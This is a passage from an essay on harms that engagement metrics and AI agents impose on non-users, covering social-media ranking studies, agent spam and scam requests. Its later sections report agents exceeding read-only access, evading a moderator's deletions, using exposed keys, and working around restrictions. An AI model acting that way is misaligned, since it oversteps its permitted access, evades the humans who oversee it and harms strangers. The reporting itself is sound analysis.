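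Hu and Wager (2022), in *Switchback Experiments under Geometric Mixing*, calculate how much carryover between periods reduces accuracy in systems where the effects of the past fade at a steady rate. With standard designs, the error shrinks in proportion to T^(−1/3), where T is the length of the experiment, so halving the error takes an experiment eight times as long. Without carryover, the error could shrink as fast as T^(−1/2), and four times as long would be enough. Discarding the data from the start of each period, while the effects of the previous one wear off, brings the rate back close to T^(−1/2).

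That remedy works only if the effects wear off within the period. A displaced worker may stay out of work for months, and a volunteer who gives up reviewing code after receiving too many poor contributions may not come back when the developer turns the agent off for a week.

### Choosing a version with a limit on harm

Measuring spillovers can also change which version a company releases. Kim, Byun and Jang (2026), in *Bias-Aware Guardrail Selection Under Network Interference*, consider a ride-hailing company that pays drivers to work in certain zones. The payments draw drivers out of neighbouring zones, so the plan that produces the most trips may worsen service where passengers already wait longest. Their method sets a maximum loss for those underserved zones and calculates a cautious lower estimate of each plan's effect there. It then chooses the most productive plan whose estimate stays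 within the limit. If no plan both meets the limit and has an expected gain, the company keeps its current arrangement.

The test used a simulation built from 3.1 million New York trips. In the scenario where only underserved zones suffered spillover losses, choosing by the best single estimate broke the limit in 16% of selections. The cautious method broke it in 0.06%, or two selections out of 3,571, but it kept the current arrangement in about a quarter of the runs. In the earlier model's terms, the cautious method sets a minimum for E for one group before maximising anything else.

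The protection depends on a correct map of who affects whom, and Kim and colleagues find that spillovers missing from the map can invalidate it. AI agents make such maps harder to draw. *Causal Effects with Unobserved Unit Types in Interacting Human-AI Systems* (2026) studies platforms where people and agents interact and the experimenter can't tell which is which. Existing methods account for either spillovers or the different ways people and agents respond, but not both. The paper combines the two approaches, but covers only effects on the people and agents on the platform.

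### What these designs cost

All of these designs reduce statistical power, the chance of detecting an effect that exists. An ordinary test of the messaging agent has 10,000 units to assign. A regional test has only as many units as there are regions, however many people live in each. Switchbacks have a similar limit. *Randomization Tests in Switchback Experiments* (2026) explains that they can produce many observations from few independent assignments.

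A rough calculation shows that the loss is much harder to detect than the gain. Suppose users' weekly working time has a standard deviation of 30 minutes. Detecting the five-minute gain with 80% power at the 5% significance level then takes fewer than 600 users in each group. Now suppose that average weekly time per resident has a standard deviation of just one minute between regions, for reasons unrelated to the agent. Detecting the loss of 0.25 minutes then takes about 250 regions in each group, or 100 million people in total if each region has 200,000. Measuring every region before the test as well would reduce that number, perhaps by a lot. But a company can measure the gain in a week from its own logs, while measuring the loss requires surveying strangers across hundreds of regions.

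The cost of avoiding interference is easier for a company to justify when interference loses it money. Airbnb wants to know how a fee affects its total bookings, so it loses money if interference distorts the estimate. If the developer of the messaging agent paid for the regional test, it would learn that its users gain 4.5 minutes instead of five. It would also learn how the agent affects non-users, but that would give it no commercial reason to change anything.

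Spending more does not make these comparisons work for harm that spreads evenly around the world. If agents add many errors to a reference site that people in every country read, readers in treated and untreated regions see the same errors, so the harm cancels out when the developer compares regions, just as it did when comparing users. A switchback helps only if the errors disappear when the agents stop. Otherwise the developer has to compare the site before and after the agents arrived and work out what else changed in the meantime.

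## Social media as a precedent

Social media companies used user-side metrics to choose products long before AI assistants were common, so there is far more evidence about the effects on people other than the users. Leaked Facebook documents describe political parties and publishers changing what they posted to suit a ranking formula. Researchers have since tested whether feeds make people more hostile to their political opponents, and some of the largest experiments found no measurable effect.

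### How a feed ranks posts

People on X, formerly Twitter, write about 400 million posts a day and each read only a few hundred, according to *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good*. To select those few hundred, a recommender system removes clearly illegal material, picks candidate posts for each user and then ranks them.

To order them, the system predicts how likely this user is to like each post, comment on it or share it. It multiplies each probability by a weight that the company has chosen, and adds up the results:

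score = (weight of a like × chance of a like) + (weight of a comment × chance of a comment) + …

The highest scores go to the top of the feed, and whatever the user then does becomes data for the next round of predictions.

Suppose a like has a weight of 1 and a comment a weight of 30, values Facebook used in 2018. A user has a 20% chance of liking a friend's holiday photo and a 1% chance of commenting on it, so the photo scores 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5. The same user has a 5% chance of liking a politician's attack on an opposing party and a 4% chance of commenting, so the attack scores 0.05 + 1.2 = 1.25. The attack ranks above the photo, although the user is four times as likely to like the photo. This simple formula also gives a furious comment the same weight as a friendly one.

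*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) found signs of this problem among 715 American users. Posts from accounts people followed tended to match the values they said they held, with an average correlation of 0.30. Posts the algorithm promoted tended slightly to conflict with those values, with an average correlation of −0.15. Replies were only 6.8% of the engagement recorded, but code the company published in 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Epstein and colleagues suspect that people reply to posts they object to and are then shown more of them, but say this still needs a causal test.

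The score includes information only about the reader, not about the party under attack or anyone the reader later argues with. The formula also influences writers. Politicians who see that attacks spread further have a reason to write more of them, and the harsher politics that results affects voters without an account too.

### Facebook's 2018 change

In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, announced that the News Feed would favour interaction with friends and family over passive viewing of professional content. He expected people to spend less time on Facebook but to find that time more valuable. Hagey and Horwitz (2021) used internal documents to report a second motive in their *Wall Street Journal* article, *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*. Comments, likes and reshares had fallen through 2017, and staff feared that people might eventually leave.

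The company called its new target "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. A like earned one point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text earned five, and a significant comment or a message earned 30. Multipliers then adjusted the points according to whether the people were friends, members of the same group or strangers. The Washington Post's *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* reports that emoji reactions, including the angry face, had counted as five likes since 2017.

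The change succeeded by most user-side metrics. Tests in August 2018 showed that time on the platform had fallen, as Zuckerberg expected, but the decline in comments had slowed and the number of daily users had mostly improved. One exception was that summer's user surveys, in which many users said that the quality of their feeds had dropped.

Facebook learned of the effects on other people mainly through complaints. In autumn 2018 Jonah Peretti, the head of the online publisher BuzzFeed, emailed the company to say that the most divisive material was spreading best, citing a BuzzFeed list about white people that drew 16,000 comments, many from people arguing about race. In April 2019 Facebook researchers reported a complaint from Poland, where one party's social media team estimated that the change had taken its posts from half negative to 80% negative. Stars and Stripes (2021), carrying a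 *Washington Post* report, adds that Polish parties described a "social civil war" online. Spanish parties told the researchers that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement, and some European parties said they had changed their policies to do better on the platform. Such policy changes affect all of a country's voters, including those who don't use Facebook.

These complaints are weaker evidence than an experiment. The 80% figure is one team's estimate of its own behaviour, and a party has a reason to blame Facebook for its own nasty campaign. BuzzFeed had lost 13% of its traffic in the first half of 2018, so Peretti had a commercial interest in reversing the change. But parties in several countries described the same incentive, and Facebook's data scientists came to a similar view after finding in internal data that misinformation and violent content were unusually common among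 reshares, which the formula rewarded heavily.

Facebook's fixes came slowly. In April 2019 a data scientist proposed limiting posts that had travelled through long chains of reshares. In spring 2020 Facebook stopped using predicted spread through such chains to boost civic and health posts. Staff wanted to extend this change to other subjects. According to an internal memo, Zuckerberg was open to testing it but said, "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." In August 2021 the company announced wider tests of a feed that gave less weight to how likely people were to comment on or share political posts.

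At least one fix did not reduce engagement. Nieman Lab (2021) reports that when Facebook cut the weight of the angry reaction to zero, users saw less misinformation and less graphic violence, and their activity did not change. In the ten-candidate model, this corresponds to a correlation close to zero between user benefit and outsider benefit for that choice. Facebook could have made the change years earlier without losing users, but it had no reason to do so based on its activity figures.

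Facebook spokesman Andy Stone denied that a ranking change was the source of the world's divisions and said some partisan divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, said people find ways to exploit any optimisation and Facebook had a team working to limit this. He also said the company had come to think that for sensitive subjects such as politics, the drawbacks of engagement metrics outweighed the benefits. In *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong*, Clegg (2021) replied for the company to the newspaper's whole series, accusing it of cherry-picking quotations and saying that some of the fixes researchers suggest have drawbacks worse than the problem. Leaked memos are a selection, and nobody outside the company can tell how typical they are, but Clegg doesn't discuss the 2018 change.

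### Asking users what they want to see

If counting clicks is the problem, a company might fix it by asking people which posts they value. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea on Twitter. In February 2023 the researchers recruited 806 users and collected two sets of posts for each: the first ten that Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown, and the ten most recent from accounts the user followed. Users then judged all the posts in random order, without knowing which set each came from.

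The engagement ranking selected angrier posts (by 0.47 standard deviations) and political posts that were more hostile to the other side (0.24). After reading the political posts it selected, users felt worse about their political opponents (0.17). They liked its posts overall very slightly more than the recent ones (0.06) but liked its political posts less (−0.18). Twitter's own A/B tests had shown that this ranking made people spend more time on the platform, so time spent and stated preference conflicted on the political posts.

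Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from the ten posts each user most wanted to see. It contained less anger and less partisan hostility than the engagement feed, but nearly all of the reduction in hostility came from removing attacks on the user's own side. The share of political posts that attacked the other side stayed about the same.

A small adjustment did better. Users rated many posts equally, and when the researchers broke those ties in favour of posts without hostility to the other side, that hostility fell sharply. Users' wishes still came first, because the interests of the people under attack decided only between posts that a user liked equally. The test drew on only about 20 posts per user, half of which the engagement ranking had picked, so the result might differ on a platform with millions of posts.

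### Does changing the feed change people?

Users in that audit said how they felt right after reading each post, which may not last. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) looked for a more durable effect on affective polarisation, which means dislike of people who support the other party. They gave 1,256 American users of X a browser extension that left their feeds unchanged for three days, then reordered them for a week during the 2024 presidential campaign. A language model scored each political post for eight attitudes, such as partisan animosity and support for undemocratic practices, and flagged any post that expressed at least four. About one post in ten was flagged.

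The extension pushed flagged posts far down some users' feeds, so they saw 91% fewer than their control group. It added flagged posts to other users' feeds, so they saw 23% more than theirs. Afterwards, everyone rated their warmth towards the other party from 0 to 100. Users who saw fewer flagged posts were 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group, and users who saw more were 2.5 degrees cooler. Piccardi and colleagues compare each shift to about three years of change in American partisan feeling, though given the margins of error, the shifts could be anywhere from almost zero to more than four degrees.

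In the 2024 preprint, neither change had a statistically significant effect on time spent, likes or reshares. This is only weak evidence of another zero correlation, because the study was small for detecting such effects. Users who saw more hostile posts had a reshare rate of 1.07%, against 0.52% in the control group. With a few hundred people, that difference could easily be due to chance. If it were real, a platform testing millions of users would detect it quickly and might well choose the more hostile feed.

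Research on the 2020 US election points the other way. Meta, Facebook's parent company, worked with academics on experiments that changed real users' feeds. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* describes an experiment that cut the content 23,377 users saw from politically like-minded sources by about a third. Users saw more content from the other side and less uncivil language, but the change had no measurable effect on any of eight measures of attitude, including affective polarisation, extremity of views and belief in false claims. Guess and colleagues (2023) tested the ranking algorithms of Facebook and Instagram and, according to Milli and colleagues, found no significant effect on affective polarisation between two weeks and three months after the start.

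These null results are strong evidence because the samples were large and the estimates precise. One possible explanation for the difference is that Piccardi and colleagues targeted hostile posts, whereas the 2020 experiments changed the sources or order of posts. That can't be the full explanation, since users in the like-minded experiment did see less incivility. Another possibility is that the 2024 effect was short-lived. When Piccardi and colleagues surveyed people the day after the experiment ended, they could no longer detect the changes in anger and sadness they had measured within the feed.

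The best evidence on duration comes from Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*. They assigned 9,386 people to a control group or to one of five alternative rankings, which altered their feeds on Facebook, X and Reddit for six months around the 2024 election. The alternatives reduced affective polarisation by 0.03 standard deviations on average, including a 1.5-degree fall in the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other. They did not affect empathy for the other side or support for partisan violence. The alternatives reduced time spent on Facebook by 0.37 minutes a day and increased time spent on X by 0.32. On these figures, a manager who looked only at time spent would reject the less polarising rankings at Facebook and adopt them at X.

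Together, the experiments suggest that reordering one person's feed has a small effect on that person's attitudes, and perhaps none when the reordering does not target hostile posts.

### One person's feed and a whole society

Each of these experiments changed the feeds of a small share of users and left everyone else's unchanged. If the 2018 formula made Polish parties harsher, a similar experiment in Poland would have missed that effect, because treated and control users would have seen the same harsher parties, in the feed and on television. Milli and colleagues make this point about the 2020 study of ranking algorithms, which could not detect changes in what people choose to post.

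The null results therefore do not rule out a large effect through writers and politicians, but they are not evidence for one. The case for such an effect rests mostly on the complaints to Facebook. Multiplying Piccardi and colleagues' two-degree effect by the population would be just as unsafe, because the effect could change if everybody saw less hostility. It might grow if politicians stopped producing hostile content, or fade if people got used to the new feed.

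Testing this would require changing the ranking algorithm across whole countries. By April 2020 Facebook was altering the reshare formula in a few countries, including Ethiopia and Myanmar. Comparing these countries with similar ones could in principle have shown whether parties and publishers changed what they wrote. But Facebook presumably chose them because the danger there was high, so any differences would be hard to interpret.

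### What people would pay to have everyone leave

Another approach is to ask people to put a price on a change that affects everyone around them. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2025) did this with American college students who used TikTok or Instagram.

The researchers first asked students how much they would need to be paid to deactivate their account for four weeks while everybody else kept theirs. A computer drew an offer, and a student chosen for the study would receive it only if it was above the lowest amount they had accepted. This gave students a reason to answer honestly, because asking for more could not raise the payment and might lose it. The second question was the same, except that all participating students at the university had also been asked to deactivate. For the third, students chose between deactivating every participating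 student's account, including their own, and leaving them all active. Further choices with money attached to one option showed how strong the preference was.

The table gives the average answers. A positive figure is what students would need to be paid, and a negative one is what they would pay. The TikTok figures for users match Bursztyn and colleagues' 2026 summary, *Product market traps in social media*, and the rest come from the 2024 manuscript of the paper.

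| Four weeks without the platform | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| User leaves alone | $55 | $47 |
| User leaves after others are asked to leave | $39 | $37 |
| Everyone leaves, according to users | −$24 | −$6 |
| Everyone leaves, according to non-users | −$65 | −$39 |

The first row compares using TikTok with being left out while others use it. This is the usual measure of what a product is worth to its users, and it makes TikTok look valuable. The third row compares using TikTok with being on a campus where no participating student uses it. The difference between the two rows, $79, is the average cost to a user of being left out. Someone who loses $24 by using TikTok but would lose $79 by being left out has good reason to stay. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap. When they asked users who wished the platform did not exist why they still used it, the most common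 answer was fear of missing out.

A trap of this kind makes retention misleading because harm to outsiders raises it, whereas the user-side metrics in the earlier examples only omitted such harm. People stay to avoid becoming outsiders, so a company can gain users by making life worse for those without an account. Bursztyn and colleagues suggest that the green bubbles that mark messages from Android phones on an iPhone may be an example, since the stigma may sell iPhones without improving them.

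The result is less certain for Instagram than for TikTok. The median Instagram user still valued the platform's existence at $10, and only 25 non-users answered. For both platforms, many users declined to join a study that might require them to deactivate, and those who declined probably like the platforms more. The campus-wide deactivation never happened, because the researchers did not recruit two-thirds of the students at any university. When asked hypothetically, only 33% of TikTok users preferred to live in a world without TikTok, although 60% had been willing to pay for a campus without it.

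A check using map apps, which put non-users at little disadvantage, supports the main finding. When the researchers asked the same questions about these apps, students valued them positively even when everyone would lose them. A general dislike of phones or technology companies therefore doesn't explain the results for TikTok and Instagram.

### Harm to users and harm to others

Much of the public argument about social media concerns harm to the people who use it. *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being* pools several experiments in which people deactivated their accounts and estimates that deactivation raises well-being by 0.05 standard deviations. In the United States, families who sue over platform design mostly argue that addictive features harmed the children who used them. School districts have also sued over the cost of dealing with the effects on students, which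 is closer to a claim of harm to a third party.

A company can reduce harm to users without helping anyone else. If a platform limited teenagers to an hour a day, they might sleep better, but a political party would still have the same reason to attack its opponents. A better user survey can also detect harm to users, since they answer it, but Milli and colleagues' third feed was built on such a survey and left hostility towards the other side unchanged.

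### What carries over to AI assistants

AI developers also select for user approval. A thumbs-up is closer to a stated preference than to a click, so that third feed is probably a better guide than Facebook's formula to how a chatbot trained on ratings will behave. Such a chatbot may learn to be pleasant to its user but stay just as harsh about the people the user dislikes.

Harms from AI are also likely to be discovered late, as they were with social media. Facebook's researchers wrote up the Polish complaint 15 months after the change, and the first partial fix took another year. OpenAI withdrew its flattering update to GPT-4o within days, but users could see that problem in their own conversations. The people harmed by a feed are dispersed, and most lose too little to complain or never learn the cause. Facebook heard from political parties and publishers because they employ people to watch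 how posts perform. Someone who comes off badly in another person's chat has no staff monitoring it and usually doesn't know the conversation took place.

That privacy also removes one of the main ways feeds did damage. A conversation with an assistant has no audience, so a politician can't reach more people by being crueller in it. But privacy makes harm harder to study, because researchers can read a private chat only if the user shares it, whereas Milli and colleagues could examine public posts.

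Subscriptions weaken the incentive to hold people's attention, because a subscriber pays the same however long they use the product, while an advertising business earns more from each extra minute. But subscribers decide whether to renew, so the company still has to please the user rather than anyone else. A subscription can also become a trap like TikTok if people pay mainly because their classmates or rivals do. Funding an assistant through advertising would restore the incentive to hold attention.

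An assistant can refuse a request, which is the most hopeful difference from social media. Facebook's ranking system could only promote or demote what other people had written, but an assistant writes the message itself, so it can decline to invent an accusation, or leave out an insult and still help with the rest. Piccardi and colleagues also used a language model to find hostile posts, which shows that a system can judge how content treats absent people by reading it, before any of them complains.

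## What agents do to strangers: messages, purchases and clean-up

An agent can email a stranger, reserve a table or edit a public page with almost no effort from its principal, but someone else has to read the email, hold the table or repair the page. The agent can therefore look efficient to its principal while using up a lot of other people's time.

Suppose an agent sells a $25 service by email, and each message costs a tenth of a cent to write and send. The principal breaks even if one recipient in 25,000 buys. If each recipient spends 30 seconds on the message, together they lose about 208 hours for one $25 sale. This lost time doesn't affect the price, the response rate or the cost of a message, which determine whether sending is worthwhile for the principal.

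Bulk email took little effort to send long before AI, but every recipient got much the same message, so filters could catch it. A letter that showed knowledge of the recipient's work took a person time to write, which limited how many anyone sent and gave recipients some reason to read them. Language models remove most of the time needed to write one.

Some principals, such as spammers, ask for the burden their agents place on strangers. In other cases, the burden is a by-product of a legitimate task, such as finding customers, or the agent goes beyond its task, as at the Melbourne gym. Spammers are pleased when more messages get through, but principals who did not ask for the burden may never learn of it.

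### Spam the principal asked for

AkiraBot was a program that filled in contact forms and chat boxes on small businesses' websites to advertise a dubious service for raising search rankings. SentinelLABS's *AkiraBot*, published in April 2025 by the research arm of a security company, describes how the program copied text from each website and passed it to GPT-4o-mini, a cheap OpenAI model. The model was prompted to act as a helpful assistant that writes marketing messages. Each business therefore got its own message, which probably helped the spam get past filters. Al-Sibai's *OpenAI Is Taking Spammers' Money to Pollute the Internet at Unprecedented Scale* quotes a message to a candle company in which "Megan" offered first-page search rankings from $29.99.

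The program's logs from January 2025 listed more than 80,000 websites where a message had got through and about 11,000 where it had failed. SentinelLABS counted more than 420,000 targets across all the program's logs. A control panel showed the operator how well the program was doing. Every success on that panel was a business that had received spam, so the operator's measure of performance was close to a count of the people affected.

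To OpenAI, the spammer was presumably a paying customer with steady usage. OODA Loop's *OpenAI helps spammers plaster 80,000 sites with messages that bypassed filters* says that the spamming went unnoticed for four months and that OpenAI revoked the account after SentinelLABS reported it. OpenAI's policies already prohibited spam, but a request for one friendly marketing message looks harmless, so a model that handles one request at a time has little reason to refuse. The harm came from the number of messages, which OpenAI could have seen by looking at the whole account.

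AkiraBot was barely an agent, since a fixed script did everything except write the message. People who don't consider themselves spammers can have the same incentive. The maintainers of curl, a free data-transfer tool built into many kinds of devices, used to pay for reports of security flaws. Anyone could ask a chatbot to find a flaw, submit its answer and hope for a reward.

Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, reported in *Death by a thousand slops* (2025) that about a fifth of the project's security reports that year were AI-written junk, and that only about 5% of all reports had described a real vulnerability. Each report occupied three or four people for half an hour to three hours, so a worthless one could take up 1.5 to 12 person-hours, while its sender might have spent a few minutes on it.

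The project received about two reports a week in total, and AI-written junk arrived only every two or three weeks. Handling it took a modest number of hours, but those hours came from a small team, many of them volunteers, who can't ignore a report because it might be real. The project stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026, which removed the reward for careful researchers as well as for lucky guesses.

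### Burdens that come with an ordinary task

In September 2026, journalists, lawyers and academics began to complain about emails from iLands, a platform where people set up AI agents that look for paid work. The agents can spend what they earn on the computing that keeps them running. One recipient, the freelance writer Ernie Smith, reports in Tedium's *The Worst Spam Emails* (2026) that he got more than a dozen pitches in three days. Most offered to do research for around $25.

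One agent began its email by telling Smith that his website's page for broken links repeats a myth about where the "404" error got its name, then offered its services. Smith himself calls the story a myth, so the correction was accurate, and it was free. He was still angry, partly because he sells research and writing himself. If an agent won a commission he would otherwise have had, his loss would be a pecuniary externality. The time he spent on the emails was a direct harm, whether or not anybody bought anything.

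The philosopher Jeff Sebo, who works on AI consciousness, got about 40 emails from iLands agents in a week. *AI Agent Platform Reinvents Spam, Floods Inboxes Worldwide* (Koebler, 2026) quotes him as saying that nearly all began by mentioning his research. A few contained only questions, but most were requests for money, as a donation or as payment for work. The platform's founder, Kaixin Tang, apologised and said a review had found "no platform directive or human orchestration" behind the emails.

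That explanation is plausible, because agents with similar instructions that search for people interested in AI minds will keep finding the same professor. Any one of those emails might have been reasonable, and the burden came from getting 40. Making each email more polite or relevant would not help much, because an agent would also need information about what the other 39 had sent. Tang said the company was looking at ways to remove duplicates across agents, limit how often they write and let people stop all contact.

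The platform added an unsubscribe link, which Koebler confirmed can cover every iLands agent at once. This helps, but recipients have to unsubscribe themselves, and the link doesn't stop messages from agents on other platforms.

A user-side metric might have discouraged these agents, but because they were apparently earning very little, not because they annoyed strangers. One sent Koebler a story tip saying that almost nobody was buying. *There's a 100% Chance AI Agents Are Already Ruining the Internet* (Koebler, 2026) describes a separate agent, Kudzu, which said its owner had told it to earn money. It reported using $147.17 of computing and earning nothing, and it then emailed journalists about its failure. An owner who sees those figures may well switch the agent off. But if one recipient in a thousand had paid $200, the figures would have looked good, and the other 999 would have been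 just as annoyed.

Automated visitors can also burden a website just by downloading its pages. AI companies use crawlers, programs that download pages in bulk, to collect training data and to answer users' questions. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported in April 2025 that its bandwidth use for images and video had grown by 50% since January 2024, largely because of crawlers. Bots made about 35% of page views but at least 65% of the most resource-intensive traffic, because they request obscure pages that the Foundation has to fetch from its central servers. These figures cover all bots, including some that have nothing to do with AI.

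A single crawler can noticeably burden a smaller host. Read the Docs, which hosts manuals for free software, said that one crawler downloaded 73 terabytes in May 2024, which cost the host more than $5,000. A bug had made the crawler download the same files repeatedly. As with the badly configured price-monitoring agent, the waste didn't benefit the crawler's owner, who was satisfied and so had no reason to look for the bug.

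### One mistake, many orders

Agents can also repeat mistakes in purchases and bookings. A person who misreads a supplier's page usually places one bad order and finds out when the goods arrive, but an agent that runs on a schedule may misread the page the same way each time until somebody checks. If it orders once an hour and its owner checks once a week, it can place 168 bad orders between checks.

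This mistake mostly harms the owner if the owner has to pay for the goods, but it also affects other people when orders are returnable or reservations are free to cancel. The seller still has to pack, ship and refund the order, and other customers may find the item out of stock in the meantime. An agent might also book tables at eight restaurants so that its user can decide on the night. The user likes having the choice, but seven of the restaurants hold a table for someone who isn't coming.

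Mistakes can also repeat across users. When a thousand people read a booking page, some get it right and the others tend to make different mistakes, but a thousand agents running on one model may all make the same mistake. If the model confuses the dates on one small hotel's page, each affected user sees a single wrong booking, while the hotel receives all of them. The average error rate across all users would still look low, because most users never book that hotel.

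Limiting what an agent can do would prevent much of this harm. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* distinguishes access control, which governs the data a system can reach, from action control, which also governs what the system may do and applies when it acts. A cap of three orders a day would reduce the 168 bad orders to 21. Owners have more reason to cap spending, but a spending cap would not stop free reservations.

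Documented cases are scarce. Koebler mentions an agent that bought eggs for $31 from the wrong store in early 2025, but the person who had asked for the eggs bore that loss. The gym booking is a clearer case of an agent cancelling something at a stranger's expense. Harm of this kind may be rare, since until recently few agents could spend money without approval. It may also be hard to see, because a no-show looks the same to a restaurant whether a person or an agent made the booking. The first explanation is becoming less convincing, because one company that wrote to Koebler advertised agents with their own wallets and said that "no human approves any of it".

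### Agents that went beyond their task

The largest documented case of unwanted posting by agents began in May 2026 on DseWiki, a German site for programmers that anyone in its community could edit. OpenAI was running agents on timed research tasks that involved finding information online. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* (2026) reports that the agents were supposed to have read-only access to the internet. They found that they could write to DseWiki and used it as a message board to help each other with the tasks.

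The site had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. Agents then made roughly 17,000 posts there under more than 3,700 names, according to SiliconANGLE. Published totals range from 15,000 to 18,000, partly because the highest figure includes posts on other sites.

A moderator started deleting the pages. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Agents Hijack Another Victim Website* reports that the agents posted advice on how to recover deleted pages and changed the style of their posts to avoid removal. TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026) reports that when the moderator worked through the pages alphabetically, one agent made a backup whose name began with ZZZ. At ten seconds per post, removing 17,000 posts would take the moderator 47 hours. A bulk deletion tool would shorten that only if the posts stopped coming back.

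The moderator noticed the takeover, although SecurityWeek describes it as unnoticed for three months. Some of the agents used names such as "OpenAIResearcher", which anyone could have chosen. Outside researchers led by the Nightingale Collective later rebuilt the deleted pages and found that about 98.5% of the edits came from Microsoft's cloud service. Nolan (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters published the story.

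These agents had no ordinary users, so there were no ratings or retention figures. OpenAI itself was the principal, and the nearest equivalent of a user-side metric was the agents' score on their tasks. If a note on the wiki helped an agent answer before time ran out, the agent's score improved, so a developer who looked only at the scores would have thought the research agents were getting better.

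Satter and Seetharaman, reporting for Reuters, list other affected sites besides DseWiki: a chemistry wiki that a Massachusetts teacher set up in 2008, the personal websites of two Polish technology workers, wikis about puzzle games and a hobby site about text editors. Agents made relatively few edits to the chemistry wiki, close to 30 between May and July. Fortune (2026) reports that agents also requested a single news address at Vanderbilt University tens of thousands of times. The requests left data queries and one person's access key in a log that anyone could read.

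The Express Tribune (2026) describes this behaviour as closer to spam than to hacking. OpenAI calls it "agent spam" in its September 2026 account, quoted in *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026). Such posts may change information on a site and leave somebody to clean it up. The same account covers more serious conduct, including bypassing access controls and using exposed passwords or keys. In *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, OpenAI says the worst case it has found was the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, an AI company.

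By late September OpenAI said it had notified dozens of outside parties, and soon after it said it had notified more than 100 organisations by 26 September. TechSpot notes that a notice doesn't prove a break-in, because OpenAI also writes to organisations when it can't tell whether the information its agents reached was meant to be public. Among the organisations OpenAI has found so far, then, probably fewer suffered real damage than received notices.

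TechSpot reports that OpenAI is spending more than $500,000 a day to find out what the agents did, using roughly 7,000 specialised chips to search about 50 petabytes of records. An agent can post to a wiki with a few seconds of computing. A teacher with a chemistry wiki cannot afford a search like OpenAI's and has to read the edit history.

OpenAI's own users were among the people affected. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI models posted user images online in latest security episode*, reports 53 instances of agents posting ChatGPT users' images to image-hosting sites under unlisted links. These users had not opted out of letting OpenAI train on their data, but they had no part in the research run that posted their images. If they had given the original conversation a thumbs-up, that rating would still have been accurate about the conversation, but it would not have reflected the later posting.

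Anthropic said in October 2026 that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use, mostly by working around a restriction when it should have stopped. In one July case, reported by Fortune, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The tip ended up in spam, so it probably took little of anyone's time. But a police force that receives many false tips has to filter tips more aggressively, and may then miss a real witness. Anthropic called the overall impact minimal and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

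Outsiders often cannot tell whether an agent exceeded its instructions. In the matplotlib dispute of February 2026, an agent published an article attacking a maintainer, who could not know at first whether the agent's owner had requested the attack, had given it a general instruction to defend its work, or had no idea that it had written anything. The article was equally damaging in each case, but preventing another one depends on the cause. A developer can close the account of an owner who ordered an attack, but has to change the agent if it acted unprompted.

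### Help from strangers' agents

Some unsolicited messages from AI users are well worth the time they take to read. In September 2025, a few months after Stenberg published his complaint about junk reports, the security researcher Joshua Rogers sent curl a long list of possible faults found with AI tools. Most were small but real, and Stenberg publicly praised the findings, which led to dozens of fixes. Those fixes slightly benefit everyone who uses curl, including people who don't know they use it.

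A rule against all AI-written reports would have kept out Rogers's list along with the junk. The number of reports an AI tool produces doesn't separate useful reports from worthless ones. Neither does the sender's satisfaction, since the sender may believe a worthless report is valuable. The maintainers can tell the difference only by reading the report, which is the work they were trying to avoid.

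Some of the iLands emails may also have been useful. Smith's correction was accurate, and a few of Sebo's correspondents asked about his subject without asking for money. Sebo might have enjoyed answering any one of them if it had been the only such email he received that month.

### Incidents without a rate

These cases show that agents can burden strangers, sometimes on a large scale, but not how often an ordinary agent does so. The people who report agent spam are not a random sample of those who receive it. Koebler says that technology journalists have received much of it so far, and they are also the most likely to write about it, while people in other jobs probably just delete it.

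Discovery also depends on luck. Researchers could trace the DseWiki posts because the wiki kept its edit history and the agents had named their own developer. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI, who found 18 more sites the agents had used, told reporters it was "almost certain" there was more that nobody knew about. As late as November 2026, the researcher J. Nathan Matias was asking online whether anyone was collecting examples of agents used for harassment and intimidation. Matias (2026) expected both deliberate and unintended cases to become more common.

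A rate also needs a denominator, such as the number of tasks that agents carried out over the same period, and developers hold those records. A hundred notified organisations would be much more alarming if agents had carried out ten thousand tasks than if they had carried out a billion.

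## Fraud and abuse that satisfy the user

Andrew objected when his agent removed a stranger from the gym's waitlist, but a fraudster would not object, because the purpose of the task is to take something from a stranger. If a chatbot's message persuades a widower to send $2,000, his loss registers as a success in user-side metrics through the scammer's thumbs-up, return visit and renewed subscription.

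A developer who selects for fluency, warmth and patience, which please nearly everyone, risks also making a better tool for fraud. This can happen even though scammers are a small minority of users and the developer is unlikely to choose a version because they like it.

### What a scammer looks like on a dashboard

A scam that runs over weeks of text messages consists mostly of friendly conversation. The requests behind it have innocent twins.

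| Request | Ordinary user | Scammer |
|---|---|---|
| Put a message into warm, natural Spanish | Writing to a fiancée's family | Writing to a target abroad |
| Invent a character with a job and a past | Planning a novel | Preparing a false identity |
| Suggest a kind reply to someone who had a bad day | Comforting a friend | Keeping a target talking |

In each row, the developer's dashboard would show the same finished task and satisfied user. The scammer may look like the better customer, because someone who scams people for a living uses the product all day.

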